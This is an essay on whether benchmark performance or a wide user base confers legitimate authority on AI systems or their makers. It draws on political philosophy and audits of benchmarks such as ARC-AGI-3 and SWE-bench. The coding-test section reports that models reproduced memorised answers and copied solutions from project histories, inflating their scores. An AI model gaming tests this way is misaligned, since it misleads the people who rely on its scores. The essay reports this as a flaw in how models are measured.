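# Whether benchmark performance or a large user base gives an AI system legitimate authority

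## The question and the terms it needs

Political philosophers have long asked what gives one person or body the right to decide for others, and most of their writing on the question concerns states. The question has lately arisen about artificial intelligence (AI) companies, because AI systems now outscore people on many tests and shape how a very large number of people search, learn and work. In November 2025, Anderson Cooper of the CBS News programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, "Who elected you and Sam Altman?" Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," as quoted in Rogelberg (2026), *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*.

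Amodei had already told Cooper that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and he gave that as a reason for regulation. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* added that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) quotes two others with the same worry. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned a summit in Delhi against leaving the future of AI to a few countries or a few billionaires. Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, complained that six people were deciding the future of eight billion without asking them.

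Nobody elects surgeons, employers or parents, yet most of us think they hold at least some of their power rightly. An AI system's authority might likewise be justified without an election. Two common justifications are that AI systems get better results and that people have chosen to use them.

A version of the appeal to results caused a row in November 2026. The Axios reporter Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described an argument that she attributed to Amodei and others: once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. As an example, its proponents say that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less, if at all. Mills relied partly on unnamed sources for what people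 inside Anthropic believe, and Amodei rejected her account the same day. In a post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes for better and faster decisions, and that even if they were right we should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He distinguished governing from automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and had mixed views about the latter. It is therefore unclear how many people hold the strong view. But Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that it was extremely common in AI safety circles, and an argument that common is worth examining regardless of who holds it.

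Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) defends the appeal to users more plainly. This conservative opinion piece, which treats the year-old *60 Minutes* interview as new, argues against putting technology to a vote because the free market is already "a different form of democracy". In its view, customers show entrepreneurs where they want improvements and whether an idea is popular, so the public already steers AI, even when people's purchases contradict what they tell pollsters. A few days earlier, Obsolete's newsletter piece *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* had argued the opposite, that nobody voted for this and that a real democratic process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all.

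### The terms

These disputes run on a small stock of words, several of which (above all "authority") have more than one meaning.

Capability is what a system can do, and how well, under stated conditions. For example, a kitchen scale can weigh flour to the nearest gram if it stands level and the load is under five kilograms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people, much as a teacher uses a spelling test to compare schoolchildren.

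Power over someone is the ability to substantially affect their interests, options or beliefs, whether or not one has a right to. A landlord has it over a tenant whose lease is about to end. The philosopher Seth Lazar has done much to bring this vocabulary to AI. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar 2024) illustrates three ways of exercising such power with the example of Alice, who wants company secrets from Bob. She can break his arm, which harms his interests directly. She can threaten to have it broken unless he talks, which removes his option of keeping quiet safely. Or she can show him evidence that disclosure would benefit society, which changes what he believes and wants. Showing him the evidence may be decent behaviour, but it is still an exercise of power.

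According to Lazar, how much power someone has depends on its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people the same party can affect). A small effect on each person can still amount to a lot of power if it reaches many people. Someone who can shift each voter's choice by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one voter, but may decide the election in an evenly divided country.

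Governing power works through rules. A party has it when it sets, applies or enforces the terms on which people carry on an activity, as a landlord does by banning pets and fining a tenant who keeps a cat. This definition is close to the one in Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), where governing means choosing an institution's norms, putting them into effect and enforcing them. Whether AI systems govern in this sense, and who holds the power when more than one party is involved, are questions for the next section. A system's developer builds it, and its deployer uses it on or for other people. Northpointe, for example, developed COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and the American courts that consult it are deployers.

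Practical authority is a right to make decisions for others that give them a reason to comply. In Lazar's example, a special constable for litter tells you to pick up some rubbish that you did not drop. If she holds the office, her telling you gives you some reason to do it, though other reasons may outweigh it, and gives passers-by a reason not to interfere. Philosophers call such a reason content-independent because it comes from her office and would apply equally if she had pointed to a different piece of litter.

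She can hold the office only if someone gave it to her. Authorisation is when a party with standing to do so gives someone a power to decide. In Lazar's story, the residents of a town try to authorise a hundred constables, but a computer picks them at random, in secret, and keeps no record, so none of them can prove a claim to the job. Lazar concludes that the constables have no authority, because people must be able to establish who holds authority over them.

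Epistemic authority is a standing to be believed on a subject because one is more likely to be right about it. For example, a weather forecaster's prediction of rain gives you a reason to expect a wet afternoon, but you still decide whether to have a picnic. People have long disputed whether knowing better can ever give someone a right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to such a right "the expert/boss fallacy."

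A person or system has de facto authority when people generally obey it or rely on it, whether or not it has a right to their obedience or reliance. Many offices, for example, have someone who has always drawn up the holiday rota, and everyone follows it even though nobody appointed her. Philosophers often include a belief in the definition. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, a state is a de facto authority when it keeps public order and its subjects generally obey it because many of them, or an important subset such as officials, believe it has the right to rule. The wider sense suits AI better, because people can follow a satnav every day without having any opinion about whether it has a right to direct them.

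Legitimacy, used without a qualifier, is the moral justification for holding and exercising power over others. A tennis club's treasurer has legitimate power over the members' subscriptions if they elected her in a fair vote and she spends the money on the courts as the club's rules require. Descriptive legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a power, that it is rightfully held. If the treasurer had stuffed the ballot box and nobody had found out, she would still have descriptive legitimacy, because the members would believe in her just as firmly. The idea goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that every system of authority rests on such a belief. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decisions often shift between the two senses, and they point out that the public thought Enron and Volkswagen were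 upstanding companies until their misconduct came to light.

The literature also uses "legitimacy" in narrower senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, John Rawls and Arthur Ripstein tie it to the justification of coercive power, while many others tie it to the justification of political authority. Lazar notes that political philosophers use "legitimacy" and "authority" confusingly. He uses "legitimacy" for power that stays within its proper constraints and "authority" for the right to exercise power. For Stone and Mittelstadt, legitimacy mostly concerns that right.

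User capture means having a large share of the people who do an activity as users, whether by being better or by making it hard to leave. A supermarket's sales figures would look the same whether the whole town shopped there because it was cheap and good or because it had bought the only other site where a shop could open.

### Who, how and what for

Lazar applies three standards to anyone who holds power over others. Proper authority concerns who may hold the power, procedural legitimacy concerns how they exercise it, and substantive justification concerns the ends they use it for. Stone and Mittelstadt illustrate proper authority by asking why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, is entitled to set your bail conditions. Her procedural legitimacy depends on whether she hears your side, treats you as she treated the last defendant in your position, gives reasons and leaves you a way to challenge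 the result. Her ends are acceptable if she is trying to make sure that you come to your trial, but not if she is settling a score.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others open, as Lazar shows with a case from the COVID-19 pandemic. Governments wanted smartphone apps that would trace the contacts of infected people. The apps were expected to work best alongside manual contact tracing by health workers, but that combination could create a central database of everybody's close contacts, which would reduce privacy. In practice, an app would run properly on iPhones and Android phones only if it used a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed for the purpose. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the manual tracers. Even if they struck the balance correctly and, to go beyond Lazar's case, had also published their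 reasons, consulted widely and heard every objection, that would settle only the ends and the manner of the decision. One could still ask why two phone-software companies made it rather than the public health authorities of the democracies concerned. Lazar finds it deeply counterintuitive that the companies had the authority to do so. Conversely, a health ministry with every right to decide might have decided in secret or struck the balance badly.

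Lazar looks beyond results because he thinks power over people is open to objection whatever it achieves. It exposes them to the risk of wrongful interference, places them below someone else, and takes away their control over their common life. A good enough result can outweigh these objections, but only if no less objectionable means would do about as well, and even then people still have some grounds for complaint. Lazar does not hold all power to the same standard. If Bob loves Alice and she does not love him, she has power over him, but nobody needs to authorise it, because whom she loves is her own business. The demands rise with the stakes and are highest for power that governs, where Lazar assumes that the right to hold power must come from the governed through democratic processes.

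Some philosophers deny that the "who" question needs a separate answer. Lazar cites Richard Arneson as a source for the view that a right to exercise power comes solely from the competence to use it wisely. Lazar rejects this view, but if it is true, good results come much closer to establishing a right to decide than he thinks.

### The two inferences

The appeal to results, in full, goes like this.

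- A1. The system scores higher than people on tests of some activity.
- A2. So it would decide better than people in that activity.
- A3. So it, or its maker, has a right to decide there.

The appeal to users has one step more.

- B1. Very many people use the system.
- B2. So they endorse it.
- B3. So they have consented to it.
- B4. So it, or its maker, has a right to set the terms on which they carry on the activity.

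In the terms above, A1 is a claim about capability, usually in the form of a benchmark score. A2 moves from the test to the activity itself, for example from answering exam questions about medicine to treating patients. A3 is a claim to practical authority. B1 is a headcount. B2 attributes a favourable attitude to the people counted, and B3 treats that attitude as an act of consent, which is one form of authorisation. B4 is a claim to rightful governing power. Both lists therefore end with an answer to Lazar's question of who may hold power, but neither specifies whether the holder is the machine or the firm.

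The two inferences are independent, since a system could top every benchmark with no users, or be mediocre and have a billion. In conversation, people tend to combine them ("everyone uses it because it is the best") and then answer doubts about the scores by citing popularity, or the reverse. The following sections first examine an assumption in both lists, that AI systems or the firms behind them are in a position to govern anyone, and then test each step separately.

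## Whether AI systems govern, and who holds the power when they do

Pocket calculators are better than almost everyone at long division, and most people have used one, but nobody asks what gives calculators the right to rule, because they have no power over anyone. If chatbots and screening programs had no power over anyone either, there would be no reason to ask whether benchmark performance or a large user base gives them legitimate authority.

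Lazar thinks AI systems, unlike calculators, can be "automatic authorities", which he defines as automated systems that serve to exercise power over people by largely determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options will be. This definition requires only power, so a system can meet it without having any right to do what it does. The system doesn't have to be sophisticated either. Lazar holds that much the same moral and political questions arise whether it runs on a deep neural network or a simple statistical regression. A crude points formula therefore qualifies if it decides who gets a council flat, while a chess program doesn't, however well it plays.

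Lazar also distinguishes power over people from "power to", the ability to get things done. AI provides a good deal of the second kind, for instance to people who cannot afford professional advice, and he thinks the main questions about it are how to share it fairly and keep it from people who would use it to do harm. When people say how much a chatbot helps them, they are usually talking about "power to". Even if they are right, someone may still have power over them.

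### Screening, refusing and answering

Current AI systems affect people's interests, options and beliefs, just as Alice could affect Bob's.

Screening affects people's interests. When an employer uses a program to rank two thousand applications for one job, the people at the bottom lose their chance of the salary. Lazar's examples include loans, insurance prices, visas, housing and detention before trial. He says that the person or organisation using the program exercises the power in these cases, and most rejected applicants would agree.

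ChatGPT and similar systems affect users' options by refusing requests that their makers prohibit, such as requests for pictures that include a celebrity's face. Lazar calls this "technological management", a term from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword that means making unwanted behaviour impossible instead of punishing it. A speed camera punishes fast driving, while a limiter in the engine prevents it. The companies say they are aligning their models with human values. Lazar accepts that this is partly true, but says they are also using the models to govern users. He complains that the rules are ambiguous and that users have no recourse when a model applies them. Philosophers dispute whether accepting terms of service amounts to consent.

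AI systems that answer questions affect what people believe. Many people already learn where to vote or get vaccinated from results chosen by Google's search algorithm, and Lazar expected that language models might take over this role. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot built on ChatGPT that the British government tried out for questions about its services. If it wrongly told a woman caring for her father that she could not claim an allowance, she might never apply, even though no official had refused her. Stone and Mittelstadt grant that the chatbot may be efficient and convenient, but worry about giving OpenAI control over how the public deals with its government.

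An AI system governs when it sets, applies or enforces the terms on which people carry on an activity. The refusing chatbot is the clearest case, because the company writes the terms and the model applies and enforces them on the spot. The screening program also governs, because it applies an employer's terms of entry to a job. Answering questions usually doesn't count as governing. A chatbot that gets the tide times wrong may leave a walker stranded, which is a serious harm, but it has not set any terms for walking on beaches. It would come much closer to governing if it were the only practical way to get something she needed, as GOV.UK Chat might be if the government closed its phone lines. The premise that AI systems govern is therefore true of only some uses, and the appeal to a large user base also counts people the system doesn't govern, such as someone who asks for a soup recipe.

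### The Algorithmic City

The examples so far have involved one person and one program, but a lot of software connects people to each other. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) argues that computing has changed political life most through software of this kind. Lazar calls the network of social relations that run through algorithms the "Algorithmic City", and the systems themselves "algorithmic intermediaries". They include social media, online marketplaces, search engines, email filters, the software that monitors warehouse workers, and chatbots, which people use to write messages and to summarise the ones they receive. A telephone wire is a passive intermediary, but an algorithmic one can monitor the dealings that pass through it and alter them as they happen, so it partly determines what those dealings are. Uber's app, for example, carries messages between drivers and passengers,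 but it also matches them, and they would not have met otherwise.

The philosopher Renée Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, identifies two distinctions in Lazar's account of this power. Extrinsic power constrains people from outside, typically with a threat, while intermediary power shapes the relations it mediates. Coercive power penalises disobedience, while pre-emptive power arranges people's options so that disobedience is difficult or impossible. Meta used intermediary, pre-emptive power in its virtual world Horizon when it responded to concerns about virtual sexual assault by putting a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar. The boundary stopped users from getting close enough to commit an assault, whereas criminal law leaves assault possible and punishes it afterwards.

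Lazar thinks this sets government by algorithm apart from government by law, since a law has to be public to be effective and a design choice can be invisible. Jørgensen disagrees. She points out that some options, such as being married, having a credit rating or scoring a touchdown, exist only because a set of rules creates them. Whoever controls the rules can make such an option impossible for some people just by leaving them out. American women could not get credit in their own names until 1974, and nobody had to threaten them with prison to prevent it. All-purpose options such as speaking are hard to block by any method. When the Chinese authorities suppressed criticism, protesters held up blank sheets of paper in the street and got past online filters by posting walls of text that repeated the characters for "good" and "yes". Jørgensen thinks that how completely a ruler can pre-empt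 us depends much more on the kind of option than on whether the ruler uses code or statutes.

Jørgensen's criticism implies that AI's power is less novel than Lazar suggests, but it strengthens the case that this power needs justifying. Most of us think a state must justify its rules about who may vote or be a child's legal parent, even though those rules work mainly by omission. If a platform's design choices work the same way, it is hard to see why they should be exempt. Jørgensen and Lazar agree that designing and managing these intermediaries is governance.

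### Is an AI system only a tool?

One could accept all of this and still deny that AI systems hold any power. The council, not the parking machine, fines motorists, and complaints about a fine should go to the council. On this view, people subject to an AI system are likewise really subject to whoever runs it, and any authority belongs to them.

Lazar accepts the objection for many systems. If a program only carries out rules that somebody wrote in advance, or if its designers or deployers effectively control it, then those people have the power. But he thinks a system itself very likely has power over someone if it can substantially affect that person, it can do otherwise, and no other agent effectively controls it. He has in mind systems that learn their own behaviour and work too fast, and on too large a scale, for their makers to control. He stresses that the three conditions are quite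 different from those for being a moral agent, let alone for being conscious. He considers ChatGPT and Claude "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users.

This is in tension with a footnote in Lazar's account of the Algorithmic City, where he says that our relations with bots still reduce to relations with the people who design or deploy them. He adds that generative AI may one day change that but has not done so yet.

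The two statements differ on what counts as effective control. A developer can retrain its chatbot or withdraw it from sale, which gives it a great deal of control, but it cannot read every reply before a user does. Similarly, a nightclub's owner sets the dress code and can sack the doorman, but the doorman decides whether each person's shoes meet the code. Most people would say that both have power over the queue. If chatbots are like doormen, the tool objection is right that the company has power, and its only mistake is the assumption that the company alone has it.

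Even if the objection holds, the power behind these systems still needs to be justified. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the legal philosopher John Danaher considers whether the real threat comes from the elite who program such systems. He replies that the programmers may not understand the systems either, and that even if they do, political authority in the hands of a small group of experts "should provide us with no real solace".

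"Whoever runs it" doesn't always refer to one party, either. The vendor of a hiring program may have chosen which traits count in an applicant's favour, and the employer may have set the passing score. Stone and Mittelstadt hold that everyone with a substantial say in the design, deployment or use of such a system needs to be entitled to that say. Jørgensen adds that governance can happen with no particular agent in charge. If forty firms each buy a program that marks applicants down for gaps in employment, people who stopped work to care for a sick parent are shut out of an entire trade, even though no firm decided that they should be. Lazar, who applies the word "power" only to agents, would describe this as the effect of a social structure. On either description, the people affected have grounds for complaint but no obvious party to complain to.

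### Whether a machine could hold authority

The inferences from benchmark performance and from a large user base both lead to the conclusion that the system "or its maker" has a right to decide, but it is not obvious that a machine can have such a right.

The usual test comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that law always claims authority over its subjects and asked what something must be like to be able to make that claim. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013) summarises his view as saying that an authority mediates between people and the reasons that apply to them. For example, when a police officer directs traffic at a junction, drivers stop when she raises her hand instead of each judging whether it is safe to go. Bix (2023) explains that a directive, on this view, gives people both a reason to act and a second-order reason to set aside certain competing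 reasons. A driver who takes the officer's signal this way will not pull out merely because the road looks clear.

Leiter (2010), in a post on his blog *Leiter Reports*, sets out two prerequisites for being able to claim authority. A directive must express someone's view about what ought to be done, and its subjects must be able to understand it without going back to the reasons it was supposed to rest on. "Pay a fair rent" fails the second requirement because a tenant would have to work out for herself what is fair, which the directive was meant to spare her. "Pay £600 on the first of the month" meets it. A wicked decree can meet both requirements, since they don't determine whether the claim to authority is true.

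A chatbot easily meets the second requirement, since "Take the second exit" is as clear from a machine as from a policeman. It is harder to say whose view the instruction expresses. Owens's *What is the problem with authority* quotes Raz as saying that we impose duties on others "simply by expressing an intention to do so", and it is doubtful that a language model has intentions to express.

Rabanos and Spaić (2026), in *The Death of the Legal Author*, apply these ideas to AI and law. In practice, they say, Raz requires that a would-be authority can communicate its directives and that people can identify them without weighing up the underlying reasons. They add that it must be able to issue directives. On the common view, there must also be an intention behind the words. Rabanos and Spaić argue that ChatGPT has no intentions, but they think the common view is mistaken. They conclude that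 law does not need an intention behind it, because a system without intentions can produce legal texts, and people can interpret those texts to arrive at legal norms.

One of their examples comes from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In November 2023 the councillor Ramiro Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written an entire ordinance from his 49-word prompt and that the city's 35-member council had adopted it. He had kept quiet about its origin because he thought the proposal would otherwise never have reached a vote. The case is good evidence that the words of a law need no human author, but not that ChatGPT had any authority, since the text bound nobody until the council voted for it. A Massachusetts bill that the state senator Barry Finegold drafted with ChatGPT's help included a clause attributing any errors to its human authors, to avoid confusion on this point.

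A machine might claim authority through somebody else. The law is not a person either, and Gardner, in *How Law Claims, What Law Claims*, discusses the suggestion that it makes its claims through its officials. (Ronald Dworkin objected that the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought law incapable of creating moral obligations, so Holmes could hardly have been claiming on the law's behalf that it did.) A company could similarly announce that its model's decisions are final, but then the company would be making the claim, not the model. *Must the Law Be Capable of Possessing Authority?* (2012) argues that something may claim authority without being able to possess it, so a chatbot that firmly tells users what they must do may still have no authority over them. On Raz's account, then, the maker or the deployer is a much better candidate for a right to decide than the machine. People who credit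 language models with views of their own will find this less convincing.

### Power that somebody has already authorised

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. According to Stone and Mittelstadt, he also claims that AI creates no new need for legitimation, because institutions use it inside systems that are already coercive, or because it does not make their coercion more pervasive. American judges, for example, could jail defendants before trial long before they had computer-generated risk scores. On this view, if their power was legitimate then, the scores give no new reason to question it.

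Stone and Mittelstadt grant that existing legitimate powers need no further authorisation, so an insurer that prices premiums with an algorithm, or an employer that screens applicants with one, may already have all the legitimacy it needs. But they think Himmelreich should have looked for a new relation of power, which arises when either the parties or the power changes. They argue that both changed with COMPAS, because Northpointe gained an influence over pre-trial detention that had belonged to the state, and judges began to rely on complex, opaque assessments.

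*The contractual vacuum* describes the same shift in public procurement. When an authority buys an AI system, the factual basis for its decisions moves outside it, though it stays formally responsible for them. In the Netherlands, the District Court of The Hague found that an algorithmic framework for detecting welfare fraud breached the right to private life because it was not transparent or foreseeable enough. The ruling concerned legality rather than legitimacy, but the court clearly did not think that the state's undisputed power to look for benefit fraud settled whether it could use the new method.

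Stone and Mittelstadt's reply is weakest on how much a way of deciding must change before it needs new authorisation. A judge who switches from handwritten notes to a spreadsheet has changed how she works, but nobody would think she needs to be authorised again. Their phrase "substantially different" leaves hard cases. The most plausible test is whether someone new settles a question that the authorised person used to settle. An employer that sets its software to reject anyone without a driving licence is still choosing its own hiring criteria. If it buys a program in which the vendor has defined what a good employee is, a vendor that no one authorised is choosing some of those criteria.

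### Rule by algorithm

Danaher offers the best-known argument that some of this power could not be legitimate even if a government held it. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part, as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. People may still be involved to varying degrees. A tax authority could use an algorithm to list people to audit, let it issue summonses while an official can step in, or let it run without supervision.

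Danaher argues that legitimate public decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces the scope for both, and so threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. His example of this reduction is Amazon's "chaotic storage" warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so quite different products end up side by side. The method reduces waste and moves stock faster, and every worker can understand its purpose, but nobody can find anything without the algorithm's directions. Danaher fears that public institutions will drift the same way through a series of sensible steps, until nobody can understand the result.

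Danaher argues that citizens need to know more than roughly how a system works, for example that it picks out likely tax evaders, because a state that treats them as moral equals must let them examine and challenge the factors it uses against them. Lazar similarly requires that governing power be public enough for people to challenge it. Danaher admits that governments could in principle build more intelligible systems, but thinks that trade secrets, machine learning and the complex interactions between programs make this exceptionally difficult. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* is more hopeful, because many systems use fairly readable methods such as decision trees, and there are promising ways to explain particular outputs of even the complicated ones. Danaher does not want to get rid of these systems, since they catch tax evaders whom overstretched officials miss. He also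 takes seriously, without endorsing it, the suggestion that they could be less biased than the officials.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, rejects the argument's first step, that opacity by itself makes a government illegitimate. He argues that opacity does so only because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of what rulers owe the public. Juries, for example, deliberate in secret and give no reasons, yet most people accept their verdicts as legitimate. A minister who governs in secret is different because she is evading a duty to answer to the public. But Volkov argues that an algorithm does not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense. The standards that philosophers developed for human rulers therefore apply to it with less force, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate must find new grounds.

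Volkov's reply works only if the algorithm itself rules. Where ministers chose the system and could switch it off, they still owe the public an explanation, and delegating to a system that has no such duty does not remove theirs. If no one controls the system, its lack of duties seems like a reason not to let it rule, just as being impossible to hold accountable would not qualify a person to run the courts.

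There is at least one ground of the kind Volkov asks for. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on disagreement and resistance among its own officials, and that the American founders took this for granted when they divided power. Jørgensen, who otherwise plays down the differences between code and law, also notes that automated censorship gives officials fewer chances to let a case go. A clerk can refuse to process an order she believes is unlawful, and a government with ten thousand clerks has to take that into account. If it replaced them with software that carried out every order, it would lose this check even if the software were accurate and completely transparent.

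## What a benchmark score shows about competence in an activity

The government in that example knew that its software was accurate. A real government would have to infer this, often from a benchmark score. The appeal to results starts with the same inference, that since a system scores higher than people on tests of an activity (A1), it decides better than people in the activity itself (A2). We make similar inferences about people. Someone who passes a practical driving test can probably drive, because the test consists of driving on ordinary roads. Passing only the written theory test is weaker evidence, because that test involves no driving.

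### How a benchmark produces a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses the term "phenomenon" for the ability that researchers want to measure. Researchers choose tasks to represent the phenomenon and a metric to score the answers, then use the scores to support a claim about it. GSM8K, a popular benchmark, was designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are word problems for schoolchildren, and an answer is marked right only if it exactly matches the correct one. A score of 90% directly shows only that the model got nine in ten of those problems right.

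Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the phenomenon being tested. Psychologists developed the idea for tests of things they could not check directly, such as personality. A benchmark can lack construct validity because its tasks leave out part of the phenomenon, like a French exam with no listening paper, or because they require an unrelated skill. For example, a model may lose the mark for a correct answer in the wrong format. The tasks may also be unrepresentative. Some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's results on it are a poor guide to how well it calculates with large numbers. A2 depends most on predictive validity, which is whether scores predict later performance, and ecological validity, which is whether the test resembles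 the real setting.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. While 78.2% defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, nearly half of those definitions were of disputed concepts, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Only 32.4% included a comparison with people, which A1 requires, and 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting, which would help with the move to A2.

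These figures show how often researchers justified their benchmarks, and a benchmark that nobody has justified may still be a good one. The review also left out tests that companies release without peer review, and two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately. Still, its assessment of GSM8K is a useful example of how to read any score, because people who cite a score often have a broader ability in mind than the one the benchmark clearly measures. The review found GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, though models had probably been trained on some of the questions, and less clearly valid as a measure of "logical reasoning" in general.

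### One model, two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on the same day. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% in one test set-up and 99.9% in the other.

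The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and in it Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness used features that OpenAI had designed for Astra, which let the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record of a long game instead of losing the beginning. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result in the standard harness.

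OpenAI had argued for such a change two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games under the official harness and 38.3% with the two settings on. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but its argument is fair because its products run with these settings on. ARC Prize's case for the standard harness is also fair. It wants to compare all models under the same conditions, and it thinks that a truly general intelligence should manage with only its own notes.

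Which score is relevant depends on the reader's purpose. The 62.7% score is the one to use for comparing how well different companies' models play unaided, while 99.9% is relevant to someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's software. Comparing scores across the two setups is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored under the standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same comparison.

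The human baseline is also hard to interpret. ARC Prize says that people can solve all of the games, but a score also depends on how many moves a player takes, and OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. On 96% of levels, Astra under the second harness took fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize drew its roughly 500 testers from the general public and did not select them for skill at puzzles. Astra is therefore "better than people" here if that means more efficient than a typical member of the public. Nobody has shown that it is better than people who are good at such games, and A2 is usually about experts, such as doctors or judges.

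Even so, the gain is large and real. Under the standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so the choice of harness cannot explain the rise. Memorised answers probably don't explain it either, because these games are not among the public ones. Sometimes the test is the activity itself. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, which would count as doing mathematics if the proof is sound.

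ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it accepts that the world is more complicated and open-ended. Most decisions that affect other people are also complicated and open-ended. When a housing officer decides which of two families needs a flat more, no hidden rule determines whether she has succeeded.

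### The coding tests

SWE-bench Verified looks more like real work than word problems or puzzle games do. It has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before a programmer fixed it, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, with software engineers checking every problem, and AI developers began routinely reporting scores on it.

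OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, which amounts to about 16% of the whole benchmark. Many of the hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would have failed.

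Faults like these make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found one that makes them look better. Every model it tested, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when OpenAI gave it only the reference number. The models' training data evidently included some of the questions and answers. There is no reason to expect these opposing errors to cancel out.

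OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder test, SWE-bench Pro, and in eight months the leading models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that test too and withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, with some rejecting correct work and others accepting incomplete work. If that estimate is right, a model that passed 80.3% must have passed some of the broken tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post based on a separate audit of the whole set, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

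The models very probably improved. Broken tasks alone are unlikely to explain a rise of 57 percentage points, and programmers can see for themselves whether a model's code runs. But the scores don't show how much of the rise was improvement, even though answers in this field are unusually easy to check. Experts took about 18 months to find out how faulty a test of bug-fixing was, so we should be more cautious still about a test of whether a criminal sentence is just.

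### When people use the system

If an activity involves other people, even a sound test of the model would not fully measure competence in it. An experiment led by Andrew Bean, who also led the review of benchmarks, shows how wide the gap between score and competence can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models help ordinary people decide what to do when they feel ill.

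Three doctors wrote ten short scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The five options ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers then recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each participant chose a course of action for up to two scenarios and named the conditions that had led to the choice, which produced 600 responses per group.

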